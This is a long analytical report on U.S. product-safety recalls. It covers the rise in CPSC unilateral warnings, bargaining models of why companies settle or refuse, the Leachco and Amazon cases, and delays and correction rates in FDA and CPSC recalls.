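Murray (2025), in *Safe at Home in 2025?*, counted the warnings the CPSC issued after companies refused a recall. There were none in 2018, one in 2019, three in 2020, 38 in 2023 and 63 in 2024. Murray gives no figures for 2021 or 2022, but those two years can have had at most 20 warnings together, because the 2024 total was higher than the total for the previous nine years combined.

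The best estimate is that there would have been about 119 more recalls in 2025 if every company named in a warning had cooperated. Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, counted 422 recalls that year and put the total with full cooperation at 541. The CPSC (2026) gave almost the same total, 542 recalls and warnings, and called it a record.

| Year | Unilateral warnings | Recalls |
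|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | |
| 2019 | 1 | |
| 2020 | 3 | |
| 2021 and 2022 | At most 20 in total | |
| 2023 | 38 (Murray) or 26 (Sedgwick) | |
| 2024 | 63 | 305 (Murray) or about 330 (implied by Mays) |
| 2025 | About 119 | 422 |

The lower figure for 2023 comes from Sedgwick (2025), a company that manages recalls for manufacturers. Neither Sedgwick nor Murray explains the difference. One of them may have used the government's fiscal year, which ends in September, or left out some kinds of notice. Murray also counted the other years, so her figure is easier to compare with them. By either count, 2023 was well above any earlier year in the table and well below 2024.

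The recall figures for 2024 also differ. Mays wrote that recalls rose by 28% in 2025, which implies about 330 in 2024, while Murray counted 305. The CPSC reported a 32% rise in recalls and warnings combined, which implies about 411 in 2024, compared with Murray's 368. Recalls that companies expand or announce a second time may explain some of the difference. Even so, warnings grew much faster than recalls between 2024 and 2025. Full-year figures for 2026 are not yet available.

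Commissioners from both parties supported the change. Hoehn-Saric, a Democrat, told Murray he wanted to avoid a situation in which "the agency knew and the public didn't". Feldman, a Republican, had argued for years that warnings let the CPSC inform people sooner and negotiate stronger recalls.

The numbers rose again after President Trump fired the three Democratic commissioners on 9 May 2025, leaving Feldman in charge with one colleague. Six days later the CPSC announced that it had issued 28 recalls and warnings in a week, more than twice its previous record. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster noted that every action announced that day was unilateral, according to Sedgwick.

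### Sellers who do not answer

Most companies named in recent warnings are very different from Peloton. Of the 63 warnings in 2024, 42 were for products that a company in China made, exported or was responsible for. All but four of the products were sold only online. Feldman told Murray that when the CPSC finds illegal Chinese goods, the manufacturer is usually "unreachable, unfindable, or uncooperative".

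The CPSC's other powers are of little use against a seller with no office or property in the United States. Staff can file an administrative complaint, but the seller can ignore both the case and any order or fine that follows. It may also be able to close its online shop and open another under a new name. If the seller never replies, the agency cannot negotiate a recall, but it can issue a warning without the seller's cooperation or a dispute over the wording.

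Trumka told Murray that "sometimes warnings are the best we can do". He also thought warnings could keep pressure on a company, and occasionally they do. In July 2024 the CPSC warned about battery chargers made by Shenzhen Haitan Technology, which had not answered the agency's requests. The CPSC knew of 32 fires or similar incidents. Five months later the company agreed to recall 34,600 chargers and give refunds.

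Regulators can often reach online marketplaces more easily than the sellers who use them. In 2024 the CPSC warned parents about five brands of infant lounger after five babies died in loungers from three of those brands. The Chinese manufacturer did not agree to a recall, but two of the companies selling the loungers on Amazon did, and one of them offered refunds. Amazon agreed to contact the customers.

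The CPSC has also tried to make marketplaces legally responsible. In 2024 it decided that Amazon was a "distributor" of some goods that other companies sold through its site, and in January 2025 it ordered Amazon to notify the buyers and offer them refunds or another incentive to return or destroy the products. Amazon sued the agency that March.

Temu, a Chinese marketplace, has become more cooperative. In 2023 the CPSC asked four times for recalls of strong magnets sold only on Temu, and neither Temu nor the manufacturers helped, so the agency issued warnings. In 2024 companies agreed to eight recalls of products sold only on Temu, and the CPSC issued no warnings about other Temu-only products. By then Feldman had pushed to make foreign marketplaces an enforcement priority.

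*CPSC Is Tough on Chinese Factories*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that the agency still concentrates too much on manufacturers. Most of the products the agency warned about or recalled between April 2025 and April 2026 came from China, but it linked only a small fraction of them to listings on Chinese marketplaces. Those marketplaces have far more to lose in the United States than an obscure factory, so pressure on them seems more likely to work.

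### What a warning cannot do

A warning gives buyers no refund, repair or replacement. The CPSC can only advise them to stop using the product, and in some cases to destroy it. When it warned in 2024 that Camzimo bicycle helmets did not meet safety standards, it told owners to cut the straps and throw the helmets away. Owners who have to pay for a new helmet may keep the old one.

Many owners will never hear about the danger. Peloton knew who its customers were and could write to all of them. When a seller does not respond, the CPSC has no customer list, so it has to rely on news coverage, its website and its email subscribers unless a marketplace agrees to contact the buyers. An unknown brand of step stool is unlikely to get the attention that Peloton did.

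Unlike a recall, a warning also does not make it illegal to sell the product. Peloton paid $3.04 million for violating the ban on selling recalled products with 38 treadmills, but the ban did not cover any it sold in the 18 days between the warning and the recall. Some products in CPSC warnings are already illegal because they break a specific safety rule, but sellers and marketplaces can choose whether to stop selling the rest. ITIF reported that Temu was still listing a drill six months after the CPSC warned that it could explode and kill someone.

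## Why agencies and companies usually settle before an order

Most companies with a business to protect in the United States agree to a recall before the CPSC has to issue a warning or sue, though an anonymous online seller can ignore a warning with little consequence. Lawyers and economists have studied similar settlements for decades, mostly in divorce and pollution control. Their work helps explain when a company settles or fights, and why a shortage of orders is hard to interpret.

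### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

In the 1970s, probably fewer than one in ten American divorces were fought out in court. Mnookin and Kornhauser, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (1979), argued that family law still shaped the rest, because each spouse knew roughly what a judge would award if the talks failed. That expected award gave each spouse "bargaining chips", and neither had any reason to accept a deal worth less.

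"Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law" (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) identifies five influences on divorce settlements: what each side wants, what a court would impose, how uncertain the ruling is, what a legal fight would cost each side, and strategic behaviour such as bluffing. All five apply to recalls. A company may care most about the wording of the announcement while agency staff care most about refunds, so both can gain from a trade, much as a divorcing parent may give up money for more time with a child.

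Uncertainty affects people differently. If a judge awarded custody by drawing straws, each parent could expect half of the child's time on average, but a parent who dreaded losing everything might accept less than half to avoid the gamble. A small company with one main product faces a similar risk. Mnookin and Kornhauser also recognized that spite can affect bargaining, and Raw Farm's complaints of harassment suggest that anger affects recalls too.

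The law's influence on private talks is less certain than the popularity of the phrase implies. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treated it as an open question. The influence is probably stronger in recalls than in divorces, because companies often hire lawyers who deal with the same agency every month.

If a settlement saves both sides money, it is puzzling that anyone fights. Cooter, Marks and Mnookin, in *Bargaining in the shadow of the law* (1982), described a trial as a breakdown in bargaining. Talks can fail because both sides are too confident of winning, or because one holds out for a better share and misjudges how much the other will concede.

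*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out a strategy for regulators that relies on the threat of punishment. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the top it can take away the company's licence to operate. Most cases end near the base because companies know that the regulator can impose harsher penalties.

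The pyramid needs credible sanctions in the middle, since a company may not fear a regulator whose only sanction is too drastic to use. The FDA escalated quickly with Triangle, but the CPSC's pyramid has a wide gap between a public warning and an order.

Economists have modelled the same kind of bargain between regulators and polluters. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) considers polluters who join a voluntary agreement because legislation may follow if they don't. In their better-known article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the regulator negotiates with a single firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut, according to Segerson and Wu (2006).

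The firm in this model will accept any agreement that costs it less than the law it expects if there is no agreement. A weak threat can therefore still produce an agreement, but one that cuts little pollution. Segerson and Miceli concluded that such agreements could be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on how strong the threat was and which side had more bargaining power.

### A simple model of the company's choice

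The same reasoning gives a rough rule for recalls. The company has to weigh six things:

- V, the cost of a voluntary recall
- p, the chance that refusing will end in an order
- M, the cost of a mandatory recall
- L, the legal costs of resisting
- W, the loss from a public warning
- S, the profit from selling the product in the meantime

On average, refusing costs the company pM + L + W − S. It should settle if V is lower than that.

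Suppose, using invented figures, that a voluntary recall would cost a company $10 million and a mandatory one $14 million. If the company refuses to recall voluntarily, it faces a 60% chance of an order, $2 million in legal costs and a warning that would cost it $3 million, but it earns $4 million from continued sales. The expected cost of refusing, in millions, is (0.6 × 14) + 2 + 3 − 4 = 9.4. This is less than the cost of a voluntary recall, so the company refuses. If the warning would cost $5 million, the expected cost of refusing rises to $11.4 million and the company settles.

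| Situation | Cost of refusing | Company's choice when V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 9.4 | Refuses |
| Warning costs 5 instead of 3 | 11.4 | Settles |
| Agency can stop sales at once, so S = 0 | 13.4 | Settles |
| Warning costs 5, but delay halves the cost of an order to 7 | 7.2 | Refuses |

With the starting figures, the company settles only if the chance of an order exceeds about 64%. If the agency can stop sales immediately, that threshold drops to 36%. The FDA has this power over food, so it can get a recall even if it is much less likely than the CPSC to finish a case.

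Delay also reduces M, because customers throw products away and the CPSC can order only smaller refunds. An order that would have ruined a company in the first month may cost it little by the fifth year.

The inputs to the formula are hard to estimate. V includes lawsuits that the recall may provoke. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, pointed out in *Procedures for Product Recalls* that recalling a defective product may give a company little protection from liability claims and can encourage new ones. M is limited to what can be collected from the company's assets, so for an overseas seller with no American assets, pM is close to zero whatever the CPSC does.

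A company's attitude to risk also matters. In the first example, refusing costs only 0.6 less on average, but it has a 60% chance of costing 14, so a cautious owner would probably pay the 10 instead.

### The agency's side

The agency has its own reasons to settle, since a case takes up staff time, people may be hurt while it runs, and the agency may lose. It should accept the company's offer if the offered recall's safety benefit is greater than an order's benefit multiplied by the chance of winning one, minus the cost of the case and the harm done during the delay.

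Suppose a full mandatory recall would be worth 20 million to the public (the figures are again invented). The agency has a 60% chance of getting it, the case would cost 3 million, and the delay would cause 4 million in harm. Seeking the order is then worth 12 − 3 − 4, or 5 million, on average. The agency should accept any voluntary recall worth more than that, even though 5 million is only a quarter of the value of the full recall.

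A company that knows this can make a low offer or wait. ACUS noted that an uncooperative firm can often defeat a recall just by using the procedures available to it, because recalls work well only if they happen promptly.

But an agency deals with hundreds of companies, and they watch one another's cases. If it always accepts a quarter of what it wants, the next company will offer a quarter. It may therefore make sense for the agency to spend more on one case than the product justifies. However, a public defeat can lower every other company's estimate of p. The CPSC recently won a case against Amazon and lost one against Leachco.

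### Leachco: a case the agency abandoned

Leachco, a family business in Ada, Oklahoma, had about 30 employees at the time of the case. From 2009 to 2022 it made roughly 180,000 Podsters, cushioned loungers with raised sides for awake babies. It never advertised them for sleep, and it warned parents to use them only on the floor and to supervise the baby.

On 20 January 2022 the CPSC warned the public to stop using the Podster after reports of two suffocation deaths. The commissioners authorised a complaint on 9 February by a vote of three to one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Administrative Judge Sides with Leachco in Action Against CPSC*. The staff wanted public notice and full refunds.

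One of the babies, aged four months, was lying on a Podster in a crib. The other, aged 17 days, was on a Podster in bed between two adults, one of whom rolled over. Leachco had warned against both uses. The staff argued that such uses were foreseeable, because tired parents leave sleeping babies where they are, and that the soft, curved sides could block a baby's nose and mouth.

After a four-day hearing in August 2023, the judge, Michael Young, ruled for Leachco on 3 July 2024. In *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint* (2024), he noted that both sides relied almost entirely on expert witnesses. He found that the staff had not proved that the Podster was defective or that any defect created a substantial risk of injury.

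The staff appealed to the commissioners, and the parties finished filing their arguments that November. Nothing happened in the case in 2025, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* (2026). On 16 March 2026 the CPSC dropped the case, more than four years after filing it.

Most of the factors in the model gave Leachco reason to resist. Podsters sold for $49 to $89, so refunding every buyer would have cost between $8.8 million and $16 million, while the company's revenue was about $7 million a year. Few buyers claim refunds, but even the possibility was alarming for a business of that size. Leachco's legal costs were low because the Pacific Legal Foundation, a non-profit that represents clients for free, took over its defence.

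The CPSC had also carried out its best threat, a public warning, before it sued. By the time the case began, Leachco had already suffered whatever damage the warning would do, and settling could not undo it. The threat of a warning puts the most pressure on a company while the company still thinks it can prevent one.

The CPSC's *Order Vacating Initial Decision, Dismissing Complaint and Returning Case to Adjudication* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how the agency weighed whether to pursue an order. The agency compared the value of a recall with the staff time needed to decide the appeal, the cost of defending an order in federal court, and the other work its lawyers could be doing. The recall's value was uncertain because the agency didn't know how many Podsters were still in use, and parents use them for only a few months. The agency also pointed out that it had already warned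 the public.

The order relies heavily on a new safety standard for infant cushions, which the CPSC adopted in October 2024 and put into effect in May 2025. The standard stops Leachco from making the old Podster again, but it does nothing about those already in homes. It could also still have been overturned when the CPSC cited it, because Heroes Technology, which makes another infant lounger, had challenged it in a case that the D.C. Circuit (2026) did not decide until August.

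The CPSC caused part of the delay that made a recall pointless by leaving the appeal undecided for well over a year after the parties finished their arguments. A company reading the order could reasonably conclude that if it holds out long enough, the delay becomes a reason to drop the case.

The CPSC also set aside Young's ruling, so Leachco's win gives other companies no precedent. The agency took no position on whether the Podster was dangerous. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Oklahoma baby products company vindicated after four year fight* quotes one of Leachco's lawyers describing the case as one that the government "couldn't prove". That fairly describes what happened in front of Young, but the commissioners never decided whether Young's ruling was right.

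### Amazon: a case about much more than the products

On 14 July 2021, the CPSC began a case against Amazon over more than 400,000 items that other companies had sold on Amazon's site and Amazon had stored and shipped through its Fulfilled by Amazon programme. The items were carbon monoxide detectors that did not work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules.

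Amazon had sent messages to buyers and taken other steps on its own. According to NHPR (2024), the CPSC objected that the messages left out the word "recall" and other important information, and that Amazon gave buyers too little incentive to return or destroy the goods.

Amazon fought over whether it was legally a "distributor", with a duty to recall, or just a logistics company handling other people's goods. Conceding the point for these products would have weakened its position on everything else in the programme. The cost of refunds cannot explain the fight. Even at an assumed $50 each, refunding 400,000 products would cost $20 million, which is less than 20 minutes of Amazon's revenue at $575 billion a year.

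The agency had just as much to gain from a ruling, because it could then turn to Amazon when it could not reach a seller. When both sides care more about the precedent than about the products, they may find no compromise on refunds that satisfies both.

An administrative judge ruled against Amazon, and both sides appealed, according to CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*. The commissioners decided unanimously against Amazon on 29 July 2024 and issued their order on notices and refunds on 16 January 2025. Amazon sued in federal court in Maryland on 14 March.

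Amazon disputed the CPSC's reading of "distributor" and the agency's power to require proof that buyers had destroyed the product before they received refunds. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reported that Amazon also argued that its earlier messages and refunds were enough, and that the CPSC had treated other companies differently by issuing only warnings. The two sides had begun to discuss a settlement by December 2025 and were still talking the following spring.

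Amazon and the CPSC evidently did not settle, because on 24 November 2026 the court ruled for the CPSC and dismissed Amazon's challenge. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports that Amazon said it was committed to removing unsafe products from its site and had already carried out many of the measures at issue. In early December, Amazon still had time to appeal.

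| Input | Leachco | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of agreeing (V) | Refunds of up to $8.8–16 million, more than a year's revenue | Small for these products, but large if it settled Amazon's status |
| Legal costs (L) | Low, because its lawyers worked for free | Tiny compared with revenue |
| Loss from a warning (W) | Already suffered before the case began | Probably slight |
| Gain from delay (S) | Little, since sales ended in 2022 | Years without accepting a distributor's duties |
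| Chance of an order (p) | The staff lost before the judge, and the CPSC then dropped the case | The CPSC won at every stage |

The formula fits both refusals, but only if V and S include much more than refunds and sales. It would also have been hard to apply in advance, because nobody could have known in 2022 that the CPSC would lose to the company with 30 employees and beat the one with $575 billion in revenue.

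### The courts, the missing commissioners and p

Companies can work to reduce the chance of an order. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models pollution agreements in which the parties influence how likely the threatened law is to pass. Leachco and Amazon both tried something similar in court by challenging the CPSC's constitutional structure.

Three Supreme Court decisions encouraged such challenges. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the Court let companies challenge the constitutionality of an agency's structure in federal court before the agency had finished its case. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), it held that a person accused of securities fraud is entitled to a jury if the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a fine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

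*Axon* helped Leachco less than the company had hoped. Leachco's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2024) relied on it to argue that facing an unconstitutional agency was itself an injury that a court should stop at once. A district judge, the Tenth Circuit and Justice Neil Gorsuch had each refused to halt the case, according to Leachco's (2024) petition to the Supreme Court. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit (2024) held that a hearing before officials with allegedly unlawful job protection was not enough, by itself, to justify an injunction.

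The lawsuits still had some effect. When the CPSC dropped the case, it cited Leachco's earlier challenge as evidence that an order would probably lead to more litigation. A company can lose every motion and still lead an agency to expect higher legal costs if it proceeds.

*Jarkesy* probably matters less for recalls. The CPSC already has to go to court to impose a civil penalty, and a recall order is meant to remove a hazard, not to punish. A company could argue that compulsory refunds resemble damages, which juries traditionally award, but accepting that argument would extend the ruling.

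*Loper Bright*, which ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, looked more useful to Amazon, whose case depended on the meaning of one statutory word. Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon* noted that Amazon sued soon after the decision. The CPSC won anyway, since the decision hurts an agency only when the judge disagrees with its reading.

The struggle over who runs the CPSC has been more disruptive. In March 2025 the Tenth Circuit upheld the law that protects commissioners from being fired without cause, as the Constitutional Accountability Center recorded. President Trump fired the three Democratic commissioners that May, and a district judge reinstated them. In July the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the removals stand while the case continued.

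If a president can fire commissioners at will, p depends more on the White House. A president who dislikes regulation can lower it, and one who wants to be tough on Chinese imports can raise it only for some sellers. But this power would also weaken one argument companies have used against the CPSC, that its members are too hard to remove.

The CPSC lost another member when Douglas Dziak resigned in August 2025. Before he left, he and Peter Feldman voted to hand nearly all of the commission's authority to the chairman. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* describes this transfer as an attempt to deal with the loss of a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act, and notes that no court had ruled on whether it was lawful. Feldman's term ended in October 2026, but he can stay for up to a year without reappointment.

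Any company that received a recall order from Feldman alone would have an obvious argument in court. The Amazon ruling doesn't resolve that argument, because the full commission issued the orders in that case before the firings. This must reduce p for a company willing to litigate, but the CPSC can embarrass an unwilling one as easily as before.

The government has also tried going straight to court. Law360's *US Seeks Mandatory Recall Of Immersion Water Heaters* describes a suit in Washington, D.C., over Lakkzoom heaters, which had allegedly started hundreds of fires. The government relied on a rarely used provision to ask the court to block imports and sales. A court order would be less open to the objection that one commissioner cannot decide a case, and could come much sooner than an order from the agency's own tribunal.

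### The argument over informal threats

Legal scholars disagree about whether agencies should use threats to negotiate recalls. Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, calls the practice "arm-twisting". His *The Little Agency That Could* (2008) discusses the FDA when it had no general power to order recalls. The agency obtained them anyway, because a company that refused could expect a seizure, an injunction or bad publicity.

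Noah mainly objects that courts rarely get to examine such threats. A company that complies with a warning letter gives up its chance to challenge the FDA's legal claims. If it sues instead, the FDA argues that the letter was not a final decision and the case is premature. He cites a 1993 survey in which 84% of respondents said they had not pressed a potentially legitimate complaint against the FDA because they feared retaliation. Their fear does not prove that the FDA retaliated, and at a 1995 hearing two senior Democrats disputed the examples that critics had collected.

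Agencies can also use informal pressure to obtain concessions that Congress never authorised them to demand. In the early 1990s the FDA reportedly threatened to seize the drug maker Syntex's entire stock of the painkiller Naprosyn. Syntex agreed to run corrective advertisements and submit its promotional material to the FDA in advance, although the statute generally bars the agency from requiring prior approval of drug advertising.

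Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, made the best-known defence of agency threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that they are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule might write a mistake into law for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a say as the industry took shape. He thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

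One of Wu's examples was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use any application. The agency later investigated a small telephone company for allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company agreed to stop and paid $15,000.

Jerry Brito, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, drew the opposite lesson from the same case. His *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) pointed out that courts later found the agency had lacked the authority to impose such rules. He also thought Wu had left out the option of investigating before acting when an agency does not understand an industry. If facts are changing fast, officials are more likely to be wrong, and a mistaken threat still harms the company that obeys it.

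Brito used Buckyballs as his example of the damage threats can do. The case supports his point about procedure but is a weaker answer to Wu. Wu was defending threats that an agency could not enforce, whereas the CPSC had statutory authority and filed a formal case within weeks.

Most recalls involve settled industries such as cheese and furniture, so Wu's argument gives them only limited support. The better defence is that Congress has defined the hazard and provided a hearing for any company that wants one. That defence depends on the hearing being a realistic option, as it was for Amazon. A company that loses its retailers in two weeks may not survive long enough to get a hearing.

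### Why rare orders prove little

An agency may issue almost no recall orders because it is so likely to follow through on a threat that companies agree to a recall as soon as it contacts them. Another may issue almost none because it avoids confrontation, asks only for what companies will accept, and drops the rest. Both could have a record of hundreds of voluntary recalls a year and no orders.

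Research on pollution supports both possibilities. Innes and Sam (2008) describe the economist Winston Harrington's explanation for why fines for environmental violations were low and infrequent. If regulators concentrate on firms with bad records, other firms have reason to behave well to stay out of that group, so a few penalties can have a wide effect. But Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) suggests that governments may use some voluntary programmes as a weak substitute when political opposition rules out anything stronger.

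A high number of recalls doesn't prove that the threat of an order causes them, because companies have their own reasons to recall dangerous goods. They want to avoid lawsuits and protect their brands, so they would recall some products even if no agency could order it. The useful evidence comes from cases where the company would rather not recall the product.

If the threat of an order prompts companies to recall products, they should act soon after the agency makes it. Kasel and USPlabs both acted soon after the FDA's formal notices, but the FDA has sent too few notices to show whether an ordinary telephone call works as well.

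Scope matters as much, because an agency can get quick agreement by asking for less. In July 2010 Baby Matters agreed to new instructions and warnings for its Nap Nanny infant recliner. After more incidents, including several deaths, the CPSC asked for full refunds, and the company refused. The staff sued in December 2012 and settled in June 2013, as Crowell & Moring recounted. In a simple count of agreements, the 2010 one would be a success. Judging an agreement requires comparing its final terms with what the agency's staff first thought necessary, but agencies seldom publish their opening demands.

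Even the word "recall" can mislead. CPSC lists *CooCooBaby Baby Loungers Recalled Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026) among its recall notices, but for parents the notice is much the same as a warning, because the agency reports that the firm "has been uncooperative" in carrying out the recall and urges parents to throw the loungers away.

An agency's response when a company refuses is the most revealing evidence. A strong agency should escalate at least occasionally, because companies will stop believing a threat it never carries out. The FDA issued an order against Triangle in 2018 but not against Raw Farm, D&M or Arrow Reliance in 2026. The law had not changed in between, so the recent pattern looks more like reluctance to issue orders than like a threat so strong that the FDA doesn't need to carry it out.

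The CPSC appears to have a different weakness. It will sometimes fight for years, as it did against Zen Magnets and Amazon, but most of the sellers it warned about in 2025 had little reason to expect it to file a complaint.

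## How fast and how complete negotiated recalls are

Regulators rarely issue recall orders, which would matter little if negotiated recalls protected people as well as orders could. Most food recalls probably start within days, but recalls of some of the most dangerous foods have taken months to start. Companies rarely recover or repair products that have reached people's homes, and an order might not change that.

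### Delays in food recalls

The most detailed study of speed is *The Food and Drug Administration's Food-Recall Process Did Not Always Ensure* (2017), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. The auditors examined 30 voluntary recalls from the 1,557 food recalls reported to the FDA between October 2012 and May 2015. Companies took a median of 29 days and an average of 57 to start a recall after the FDA learned of a possible hazard. Two companies acted before the FDA knew of the problem, and the slowest took 303 days.

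The auditors chose the 30 recalls by judgement, with slowness as one of their criteria, so these figures don't describe a typical recall. The FDA called the cases "extreme outliers" and said that food recalls in the same period had started within four days on average, or three for the most dangerous products.

The auditors rightly doubted the FDA's averages, because the agency's database did not record when the FDA first learned of a hazard and had the wrong start date for 11 of the 30 recalls. The average delay across the sample was 33 days when calculated from the database, but 57 when calculated from the case files. The FDA's four-day average is therefore probably too low, but an ordinary recall must still start much sooner than these 30 did.

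The slowest company was Nutrex, which sold a supplement containing the stimulant DMAA. It disputed the FDA's view that the product was illegal and gave away free samples for more than eight months after receiving a warning letter.

The FDA had its mandatory recall power throughout this period, but it gave none of the 30 companies a deadline. It was also often not ready to threaten an order, because its procedures required FDA scientists to finish a health hazard evaluation before the agency could begin the section 423 process. In 12 of the recalls, the company acted before the scientists had finished, and they finished a median of 111 days after the FDA learned of the hazard.

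Some of those evaluations may have been slow because the company's recall had removed the urgency. But officials told the auditors that reluctant companies were slow to provide information. FDA staff also disagreed about the legal test. Some thought they needed "water tight" evidence of serious harm, although Congress requires only a reasonable probability of it.

The FDA can order a recall within days of a company's refusal, as it did with Triangle, but only after preparation that may take months. It sent USPlabs the formal notice 43 days after learning of the problem.

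In April 2016 the FDA set up a team of senior officials, called SCORE, to decide the hardest food cases. The agency's 2018 guidance on mandatory recalls listed the kinds of evidence staff should consider, as the auditors had recommended. The FDA said SCORE had helped it act quickly, but no audit appears to have measured the delays since. Raw Farm's 2026 recall came about three weeks after the FDA's first request.

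### What stays on sale during the talks

On 7 March 2014 the FDA found *Salmonella* in samples from a nut-butter factory run by nSpired Natural Foods. By 24 March it knew the strain matched samples from two patients. nSpired did not agree to a recall until 15 August, the same day that the FDA considered using its mandatory power, according to the auditors' timeline. The recall began four days later, 165 days after the FDA found the *Salmonella*.

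At least 14 people fell ill. Nine of the patient samples linked to the factory dated from before the FDA's inspection, so a faster response to the inspection could not have prevented those illnesses. At least three others dated from April to June, when the FDA knew about the contamination and the company had recalled nothing. The auditors don't say whether the FDA told nSpired it was considering an order, but the timing suggests the agency could have got the same agreement months earlier.

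A company can also agree to stop selling and then keep shipping. In July 2014 Virginia officials found *Listeria* in a cheese made by Oasis Brands, which recalled only cheese with the same expiry date as the contaminated product. After the FDA found the same strain in the factory, the owner agreed to suspend production and distribution. But between 24 September and 1 October the company shipped 3,332 units that may have been contaminated, even though its own laboratory had just reported *Listeria* in the cheese.

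Oasis recalled everything on 17 October, 81 days after Virginia's warning. The outbreak made at least nine people ill, including a baby who died, and the CDC also linked it to two fetal losses. A stop-sale order would have replaced the owner's promise with a legal duty. But it might not have stopped him, because shipping contaminated cheese was already a crime. He was later sentenced to 15 months in prison for it.

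A negotiated warning can leave a product on sale, as happened with Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. On 5 April 2019 the company and the CPSC, citing ten deaths, jointly advised parents to stop using it once a baby was three months old or could roll over. Three days later Consumer Reports linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, and on 12 April Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million.

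After an investigation, the House Oversight Committee criticised Fisher-Price in 2021 for selling the sleeper for years despite warnings that it was unsafe. The final week of talks was therefore a small part of the delay. But the joint warning implied that parents of younger babies could keep using a product that the company recalled a week later.

### Delays at the CPSC

Much of the CPSC's delay comes before it starts negotiating a remedy. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, covered product defect cases from 2016 to 2019. The CPSC had 1,000 active investigations in those years, and 131 led to voluntary corrective action. In 78 of those 131, staff took more than three months to make a preliminary determination, and in six they took more than a year.

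The CPSC's manual recommends a limit of three months for high-risk products. The agency also aimed to meet a target of 85 business days in 65% of cases in fiscal year 2019, but met it in 12.5%. Officials partly blamed that winter's government shutdown and said complex cases often needed new technical analysis.

Seeking mandatory orders more often would usually add to this delay. Staff need at least as much evidence to win a case as to negotiate, and the case itself then takes time. GAO counted six cases in which the CPSC had sought a mandatory recall since 2010. Most took over a year, and one took almost seven years.

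The CPSC also wasn't following its own procedure for prioritizing the most dangerous products. It has since carried out all five of GAO's recommendations. Staff have ranked cases by priority since 2022, and since June 2023 managers have reviewed a monthly list of high-priority cases open for at least 180 days. They can set new deadlines or assign more people. GAO's follow-up describes these procedures but gives no figures on whether cases now move faster.

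In 2025, the number of recalls rose but the number of units recalled fell by half. A commentator in Product Safety Letter saw this as a possible sign of improvement, since the CPSC may be catching products before they sell widely. The same figures could also result from more recalls by small online sellers, or from a few very large recalls in 2024. Nearly half of the 2025 recalls involved breaches of federal rules, which are generally easier to establish than defects.

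Injury counts don't show whether negotiated recalls are fast enough either. In *Safe at Home 2025* (2025), U.S. PIRG Education Fund linked 869 injuries and 15 deaths to products recalled in 2024, and asked how many injuries faster recalls could have prevented. Some of the injuries must have happened before anyone had identified a hazard, and nobody has published a count of those that happened during negotiations.

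### Units in shops and units in homes

The CPSC measures completeness by the correction rate, the share of recalled units that a company has refunded, replaced or repaired. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) contains an analysis, presented by agency staff in July 2017, of 865 defect cases closed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016.

| Units | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All recalled units | About 65% |
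| Still with the manufacturer (fiscal year 2016) | About 90% |
| With consumers | About 6% |
| With consumers, when the company could contact nearly all buyers directly | About 50% |
| With consumers, product priced under $20 | 4% |
| With consumers, product priced at $10,000 or more | About 32% |

The staff gave no separate figure for retailers, but said that they, like manufacturers and distributors, had much higher rates than consumers. Even those rates fell short of 100%, partly because of theft and poor stock records.

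The overall correction rate therefore depends heavily on how many units have already been sold. Suppose a company recalls 100,000 units and corrects 90% of those still in the supply chain but only 6% of those in homes. It corrects about 65% of the total if 30,000 are in homes, but only about 23% if 80,000 are. On these assumptions, the company corrects about 8,400 fewer units for every 10,000 sold while it negotiates with the agency.

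It may be normal for a high share of units to have been sold by the time a children's product is recalled. Cole's *Report Shows Injuries from Children's Products Down* describes a study of 61 recalls from 2013 in which consumers were thought to have 80% of the units. Companies had corrected or destroyed 14% of all units, but only 4.6% of those with consumers. The safety group Kids In Danger found an overall rate of 22% for children's products recalled in 2022, according to WSB-TV.

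These rates can overstate or understate how much of the danger a recall removed. A company can count a repair when it sends out a kit, even if the owner never fits it. Kids In Danger's *Two days at CPSC talking about recall effectiveness and agency priorities* (2017) pointed out that the CPSC had analysed only closed cases, while recalls with poor response rates tend to stay open longer. But many owners throw a cheap toy away without claiming anything, which removes the danger but doesn't count as a correction. Charles Samuels, an industry lawyer, told the workshop that the CPSC should compare corrections with the number of products still in use.

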